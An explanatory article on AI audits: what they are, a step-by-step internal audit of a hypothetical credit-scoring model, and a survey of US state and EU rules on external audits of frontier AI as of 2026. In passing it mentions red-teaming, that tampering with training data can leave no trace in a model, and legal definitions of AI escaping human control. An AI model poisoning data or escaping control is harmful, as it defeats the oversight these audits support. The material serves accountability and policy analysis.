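# AI audits without a legal mandate: voluntary internal auditing by developers and the case for external audits

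## What an AI audit is and who can carry one out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a documented finding. It is modelled on the financial audit, in which an accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion on whether they follow accounting rules. Standards for auditing computer systems go back at least to the 1990s, while *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces research on auditing AI to a 2014 article. Early audits came from outsiders. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites one from 2018 that found large differences in facial analysis systems' error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

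Few laws require developers to let outsiders audit their AI systems. Where no such law applies, the developer decides whether to have an audit, who conducts it, what it covers and how much of the findings to disclose. People disagree about whether developers should keep control of these decisions, and the debate is hard to follow because "audit" can refer to very different activities.

### Audits, tests and certificates

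Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found that people use "audit" for journalists' tests of systems whose inner workings they could not access, checks by a company's own staff before launch, and formal reviews by outsiders with access to the system. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a scan of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, a claim that someone has audited a system is hard to verify without widely used standards.

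An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer might measure how often its chatbot gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and get a rate of 2 per cent. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the test properly, compare the result with a criterion, perhaps a limit the developer has published, and record whether the system meets it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) to verify the company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

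In red-teaming, people attack a system as a hostile user would, to make it fail. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but an unsuccessful one proves little. Neither result shows whether the system is acceptable until someone has set a limit on how much failure to allow. The line between red-teaming and auditing is not firm. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) lists the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4 among safety audit efforts. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, does not consider itself an auditor, though *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats it as one.

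An impact assessment produces a ranked and justified list of the harms a system might cause. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because its output is open-ended, whereas an audit must reach a result such as pass or fail. Mökander and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to cover both "risk audits", which address open questions, and "compliance audits", which apply set rules. The narrower usage has a clear advantage because a regulator or a customer can act on a pass or a fail.

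Certification means issuing a certificate that a product or organisation has met a fixed set of requirements, often after an audit. The certificate's value depends on who wrote the requirements. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes a comment from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. The institute objected that certifications generally show only that a developer followed the guidelines it promised to follow, which the company or its industry has typically written. A government inspection is a check by state officials under their own legal powers. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results, and a drug maker cannot choose its inspector.

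### Internal and external audits

In an internal audit, the auditors are the developer's own staff, ideally people who did not build the system and who report to the board. In an external, or third-party, audit, they work for a body independent of the developer. How much the two differ in practice depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who reads the result.

Definitions differ on how to classify an outside auditor that is chosen and paid by the company it examines, as is normal in financial auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls such a firm a "second party" and counts only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if strong safeguards are in place, such as a ban on selling the client other services or legal liability for false assurance. Brundage and colleagues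 would add disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a friendly auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to clear precedents outside AI of auditors compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. But an auditor that meets the strict definition will mostly see only public information, because developers typically give outsiders non-public information under individual contracts.

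Auditors' access to AI systems varies widely. Mökander and colleagues use a scale on which auditors at the lowest level read public documents, those in the middle can examine and manipulate the model itself, and those at the highest level see everything the developer sees, including training data and the reasons for design decisions. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outsiders could only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described this level of access as typical of most third-party evaluations. An employee can in principle get much more access. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), insiders can get internal documents but face doubts about their independence, while outsiders may have to rely on public data.

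Managers and directors read internal audits. For external audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report, and that everyone else get a summary or a redacted version. But most audits that Lam and colleagues considered produced nothing for the public, often because the client had insisted on confidentiality. Outside auditors can also have less access than employees.

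### Models, applications and companies

Auditors also differ in what they examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model audit covers the model after its main training and before release. An application audit covers a product built on the model, such as a tool that screens job applicants. A governance audit covers the company's quality controls, its incentives, and who has authority to stop a launch. They want all three done together, with each audit using the findings of the others, because a model's developer cannot foresee every use and the builder of an application cannot fix the training data.

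Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare types of audit by cost and by how quickly their findings become outdated. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and delay releases, and their findings lose value quickly as users find new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay useful for longer because lines of authority change slowly. Gomez and colleagues place audits of the technical systems around a model, such as access controls, logging and protection against theft, between the two.

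Auditors have another reason, besides cost, to look beyond the finished model. Manheim and colleagues observe that someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model, so auditors must also examine the process that produced it, as inspectors do with medicines and nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one component tested in isolation. They add that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

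### The internal audit function

"Internal audit" can mean any audit by insiders. Schuett distinguishes this loose sense from the stricter one used in corporate governance, where the phrase means a permanent unit that assesses whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. The discipline dates from the 1930s, and such units are now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector.

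The internal audit unit exists because a board has to oversee risk, but its non-executive members work part-time and rely on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the board would like to hear. Under the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, the staff who make the product are responsible for its risks, and specialists in areas such as risk and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and report to the board. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out that the method of measuring risk is flawed.

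The Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes the profession's standards, holds that an internal audit unit can fully serve its purpose only when its head reports directly to the board and works without interference. The company does not have to employ every auditor. Gomez and colleagues describe some units that combine an in-house head with outside specialists and others that an outside provider runs entirely. Schuett admits that the design can fail because senior managers often find informal ways to exert influence, so he regards external auditors as an important complement. In the 2024 version of his article, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit.

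### An internal audit, step by step

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, set out a method for auditing a system before launch. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They tried it on two imaginary products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. A more familiar example would be a hypothetical lender with a new credit-scoring model, which predicts how likely an applicant is to repay and approves or refuses the loan accordingly. In this example, no law dictates the terms of the audit.

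Before the five stages begin, the lender decides whether to audit the system at all. Raji and colleagues leave this decision outside their method and describe it as discretionary, so the lender could call the model a minor update and not audit it.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the model is for and whom it might hurt. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of its principles, such as treating loan applicants fairly. The auditors then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which rates the severity of possible harms. The lender can limit the scope, for example by having the auditors examine the model but not the marketing software that determines who sees the loan offer, or compare men with women but leave out recent immigrants. The findings will not cover anything outside the scope. Critics call it audit-washing when a company advertises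 a narrow audit as general approval.

In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built which part, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail. They do not test anything yet. In the interviews, they might learn that the team worked hard to avoid bad loans but gave little thought to good applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. Raji and colleagues treat deciding which of two such errors matters more as a question of values, which nobody can answer without stating the organisation's values.

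During **artifact collection**, the auditors go through a checklist of the documents that should exist. The two most important are a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from. Documents are sometimes scattered or missing, in which case the auditors may write them after the fact or have the product team do so. The lender's datasheet might show that recent immigrants make up 3 per cent of the past borrowers in the training data.

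In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the model fail. They submit pairs of applications that differ only in how long the applicant has lived in the country. They also run the model on past borrowers who repaid in full, and find that it would have approved 90 per cent of the long-settled borrowers and 84 per cent of the recent immigrants. They plot each risk on a chart by likelihood and severity.

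The lender decides whether a gap of six points is acceptable. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity is close enough but leave the question open. If the lender requires the lower approval rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher one, the model passes easily, since 84 divided by 90 is 0.93. If it allows a difference of at most five points, the model fails. The lender could also change the measure and compare approval rates among all applicants, whether or not they would have repaid. Some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, as Mökander and colleagues note, so more testing will not reveal the right one. Unless the lender fixed its threshold at the start, it can choose one after seeing the results.

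**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and finish the risk analysis. With the engineers, they draw up a plan to reduce the risks, which for the lender might mean gathering more data on immigrants or having a person review narrow refusals. They collect the audit documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and write a summary report. In Raji and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the photo booth can go ahead after changes, while the child abuse tool may stall or be cancelled. The auditors can only make recommendations. The lender decides whether to fix the model and whether to publish the report, which goes to the company's leadership and product teams.

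Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and Raji and colleagues see internal audits as only one part of a larger system of checks. Outsiders could later use the documents these audits produce. Lam and colleagues describe an external auditor who works from public criteria, reaches a verdict and discloses at least part of it. This auditor can test the system directly or check the evidence that the company's own team has assembled. Direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, but checking the company's evidence is more efficient on large jobs and spares auditors from grading tests they ran themselves. Under either approach, the lender would no longer choose the criteria or decide whether to publish, though someone would still have to set thresholds such as the four-fifths or the five points.

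### Mandates, commitments and standards

A mandate is a legal duty to undergo an audit, with a penalty for failing to comply. New York City's Local Law 144 imposes one for automated hiring tools. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that no law specifically enforces. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, for example, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

A standard is a written set of practices or requirements that binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. Schuett notes that it never mentions internal audit by name, though it does call for periodic review of a company's risk management. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references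 to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and in 2026 NIST was revising it. Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The invented lender could earn that certificate for the way it manages its AI systems without anyone outside the company having judged whether 84 per cent is close enough to 90.

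## Where the law requires an external audit and where it does not

In December 2026, no US law in force required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted the first law that will, starting in January 2028. The European Union's AI Act will require an outside assessment for a few kinds of AI system once those rules apply, but it leaves most developers to assess themselves. Laws in some related fields already require independent audits. For example, New York City requires them for automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for very large online platforms.

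California, New York and Illinois use the same definitions in their laws on frontier AI. A frontier developer uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | External audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
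| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; applies in stages from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Required every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
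| California SB 813 | Enacted; the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Auditors that want official designation | Not required | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | AI auditors | Not required | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study | A commission of the legislature | Not required | None |
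| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in Congress | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Would be required | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | Draft bill | The largest developers | Would be required | Not law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Required only for some biometric systems | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
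| EU AI Act, regulated products | Enacted; applies from 2 August 2028 | Makers of products such as medical devices that contain AI | Required where the law on that product calls for outside assessment | As above |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models | Not required, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself | As above |
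| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | External evaluations, with two exceptions | None of its own |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a set of documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such harm counts only if it results from the model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,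 or escaping human control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could describe a standing contract with an outside evaluator or explain that it relies on its own staff. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but the law does not rule out answering that none did.

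Before SB 53, a developer's published safety policy was a voluntary commitment. Now California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large frontier developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If such a developer writes a yearly external audit into its framework, it has to carry out the audit, at least until it rewrites the framework.

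In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The law makes this slightly harder than the paper implies, because a developer must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. ARI also argues that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must contain, so a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about a risk because it thinks the risk unimportant. The text of the law supports this argument, since it lists subjects that a framework must describe but sets no level of safety that a developer must reach.

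*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. In this account, developers hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. However, officials have limited means of checking. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Employees who work on these risks can report violations and are legally protected if they do. The law gives officials no right to inspect a model or a developer's records, and it does not assign anyone outside the company to compare the framework with what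 the company did. ARI predicts that, without such verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

New York's law follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The law applies from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, including the use of third parties. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make rules under it.

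According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, earlier drafts of New York's Act included a third-party audit requirement, but the final version left it out. The New York State Senate text describes the legislature's aim as more transparency, in almost the same words as California's law. Both states decided that the public should be able to read a developer's safety plan, but neither required an independent check of whether the developer follows it.

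### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of its duties from California law but adds a requirement for external audits. A large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

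This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, and would have to start hiring auditors from the beginning of April. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may appear well after the duty begins.

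The developer picks the auditor and may pay for the work, but it may not make any payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer other services, which Lam and colleagues would forbid. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors after a number of years.

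Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditing companies could acquire the missing expertise before 2028.

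The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This is much more access than outside evaluators typically had in early 2026. But for security, the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, forbid them to copy or remove anything, and restrict their note-taking. The Act mentions "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor access to the model itself, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether the audit requires any hands-on testing.

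The auditor then writes a report. It must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must describe the method and the information reviewed, list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and sign the report.

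Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act permits these redactions even when officials ask to see the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The public will learn far more than it does from most current audits, though the developer will initially decide what to redact.

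A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is much smaller. The fines alone are unlikely to decide whether such companies comply. A public lawsuit over a missing safety audit might matter more to them.

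### Compliance or safety

The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe.

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", the one on frameworks, though law firms describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act. That section also contains the duties to publish reports on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act. An auditor might still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework must cover that subject, but the Act does not expressly extend the audit to the incident reports.

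The chatbot from the previous section gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 2 per cent of attempts. Suppose its developer had promised in its framework not to release a model that does so more than 1 per cent of the time, but released the chatbot anyway. The auditor would have to report a material departure, and the Attorney General could seek a fine. If the framework had set the limit at 5 per cent, the same chatbot would comply. The Act requires developers to describe how they define their thresholds but does not set any itself, so an auditor who thought 5 per cent recklessly high would have no legal standard on which to fail the company.

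In Mökander and colleagues' terms, SB 315 requires a compliance audit and a governance audit but not a model audit. The required audits are still useful, because a framework is a list of promises about testing, security and decision-making, and outsiders cannot currently tell whether a company keeps them. An auditor who reads the internal records can find out whether the tests took place, whether managers saw the results before the launch, and whether anyone overrode them.

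The section under audit forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could bring the audit closer to assessing safety. If a company has announced that its model poses no serious risk of helping to build weapons, an auditor checking compliance would have reason to compare the announcement with the test results. The law excuses false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

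The Act also leaves much of the audit method unspecified. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning for company accounts, but no equivalent standards exist for frontier AI. An auditor could argue that its work met the standard whether it reran the developer's most important tests or only confirmed that the paperwork exists.

The report also has no direct consequences for a model. The Act does not oblige the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or to delay a release until the audit is complete. A developer that releases several models a year could have one audit covering all of them, after they are already in use. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, so a yearly audit is better suited to lines of authority and internal controls, which the Act describes in the most detail.

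### Laws about auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on this in September 2026.

SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how these bodies apply, what they have to prove, and on what grounds it can suspend them. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists expertise, control of conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment among the criteria to consider. An organisation can charge the companies it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the outcome.

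The law also states that it does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers may still have a reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

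Earlier drafts were more ambitious. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, one would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards, based on California's legal requirements, and advanced safety standards for systems that go substantially beyond them. The enacted version has no commission and assigns the search for standards to working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

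AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the rules do not cover everyone who tests a chatbot. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report and must refuse work where a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

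Legislators also loosened AB 1405 before enacting it. The older drafts that CalMatters reproduces would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit, and otherwise relies on the general rule about interests. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to audit it leniently this year, and a fixed waiting period is simpler to enforce than a rule about impaired judgement.

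Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027. HB 797 itself places no duty on developers or auditors.

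These measures could also matter in Illinois, where audits begin in January 2028, the deadline for California to publish its criteria. A Californian designation would be some evidence of an auditor's competence. But Illinois does not require auditors to hold any licence, and California's compulsory register opens a year after the Illinois audits begin. In the first round of Illinois audits, each developer will largely have to judge for itself whether its auditor meets the legal test.

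### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace these state rules with a federal one, and both of the main proposals include external audits.

The Great American AI Act appeared as a draft on 4 June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on it together, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, if Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is right. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and Roll Call quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced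 AI.

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Its sponsors present uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to a summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

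Neither proposal is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House and none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The details of pre-emption will determine whether a federal law leads to more auditing or less. Illinois already lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by complying with a federal law that Illinois has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits at least as strict in substance. Congress could pre-empt state law without Illinois's agreement. If it overrode state laws on AI development for three years starting in 2027, the override could cover the start of the Illinois audits in 2028, regardless of the quality of the federal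 audits that replaced them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments and does not pre-empt state law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies than the American state laws, but it relies heavily on self-assessment. It treats AI systems as high-risk when companies build them for certain sensitive uses or into certain regulated products. Before selling or using such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

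For most sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses the system itself under the procedure in the Act's Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to approve the result, although national authorities can investigate later.

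The lender in the previous section, whose model had a six-point gap in approval rates between long-settled borrowers and recent immigrants, would be subject to this procedure if it operated in the EU. The Act would require the lender to examine its data for bias and document what it did. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, so the lender would still set that limit and judge its own model against it.

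Under the stricter procedure, in Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and testing data, demand further tests, and in some circumstances get access to the model. If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market. The Illinois auditor has no such power to block a launch. The notified body also returns for periodic audits.

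Few systems have to go through the external assessment in Annex VII. Among the sensitive uses, it can apply only to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance. Providers of these systems can still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant European technical standards, but they need a notified body if those standards do not exist or if they have applied them only in part. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, which often already involves a notified body.

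These duties were to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. At the end of 2026, the Act's conformity assessments for high-risk systems are therefore not yet required, and neither is the Illinois audit.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind frontier developers build, already apply. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and no minimum revenue applies. Providers of these models must evaluate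 them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 does not require outsiders to do any of the evaluation, and the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. Developers that don't follow it must show this by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to test their systemic-risk models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment, or if the developer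 looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to find any.

The exceptions make sense in a field with few evaluators, but both depend heavily on the developer's judgement. The company makes the initial case that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, and it knows best how hard it searched for evaluators. The external evaluators also assess the model and need not audit the company. Under the Code, signatories assign responsibility for assurance about their processes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with external assurance "as appropriate".

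Whatever the developer decides, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first fine in Illinois.

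This power is closer to the government inspections described earlier than to an audit, because the provider cannot choose the examiner or negotiate the fee. Article 92 sets no schedule, and the Commission decides which models to evaluate and when, so a developer might never face an evaluation. Illinois guarantees a check every year, but the developer chooses the auditor and the check is less searching than the one the Commission can carry out.

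### What developers still decide

At the end of 2026, a large frontier developer in the United States can decide whether to have an external audit. If it has one, it can choose the auditor, scope, criteria and degree of access, and it can keep the findings private. Its main constraint is its own published framework. If it has promised an audit there, California can enforce that promise, and from January 2027 New York can too. The developer also may not lie about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

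From January 2028, unless Congress intervenes, Illinois will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to have an external audit and publish the result. The developer will still select and pay the auditor, write the framework it is judged against, set its own limits on dangerous capabilities, impose security rules on the auditor's visits and make the first decision on what to redact. It can release a model before the audit and reject the auditor's recommendations afterwards. Other frontier developers will not have to be audited, however capable their models.

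In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice. Those that do not sign can also choose whether an outsider evaluates their model before release. Neither group can refuse an evaluation by the Commission. From December 2027, most providers of high-risk systems will have to carry out their own assessment, and they can hire an external auditor to check it.

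## The case for leaving audits to developers

People who want to leave audits to developers generally agree that someone should check AI systems, but they want the developer to decide whether an outsider does it. In 2023, NTIA asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and its *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites many that opposed compulsory audits. The Developers Alliance, an association of software developers, wrote that "AI accountability measures should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed". TechNet, a network of technology executives, considered mandatory independent audits premature. Business Roundtable (2023), which represents more than 200 chief executives, wanted each organisation to choose safeguards to suit its industry and uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a "flexible" framework developed through a voluntary process.

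BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposes mandatory external audits for now, but it told NTIA that the law should require companies to write impact assessments of their own high-risk systems. Regulators could ask for these during an investigation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, accepts outside assessments "in appropriate contexts".

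Some officials also prefer voluntary measures. In May 2026, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was arguing for a voluntary government preview of new models, according to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models, Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Both sides of the regulation debate disliked the details once the White House had settled them, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*.

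### What insiders know

BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* points out that a company's employees may already know the product well, have the technical skills to examine it, and have colleagues in other disciplines to consult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes a similar point and concludes that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal work. Using this point to argue against mandates assumes that insiders know more than outsiders can learn and that their knowledge makes their audits more reliable.

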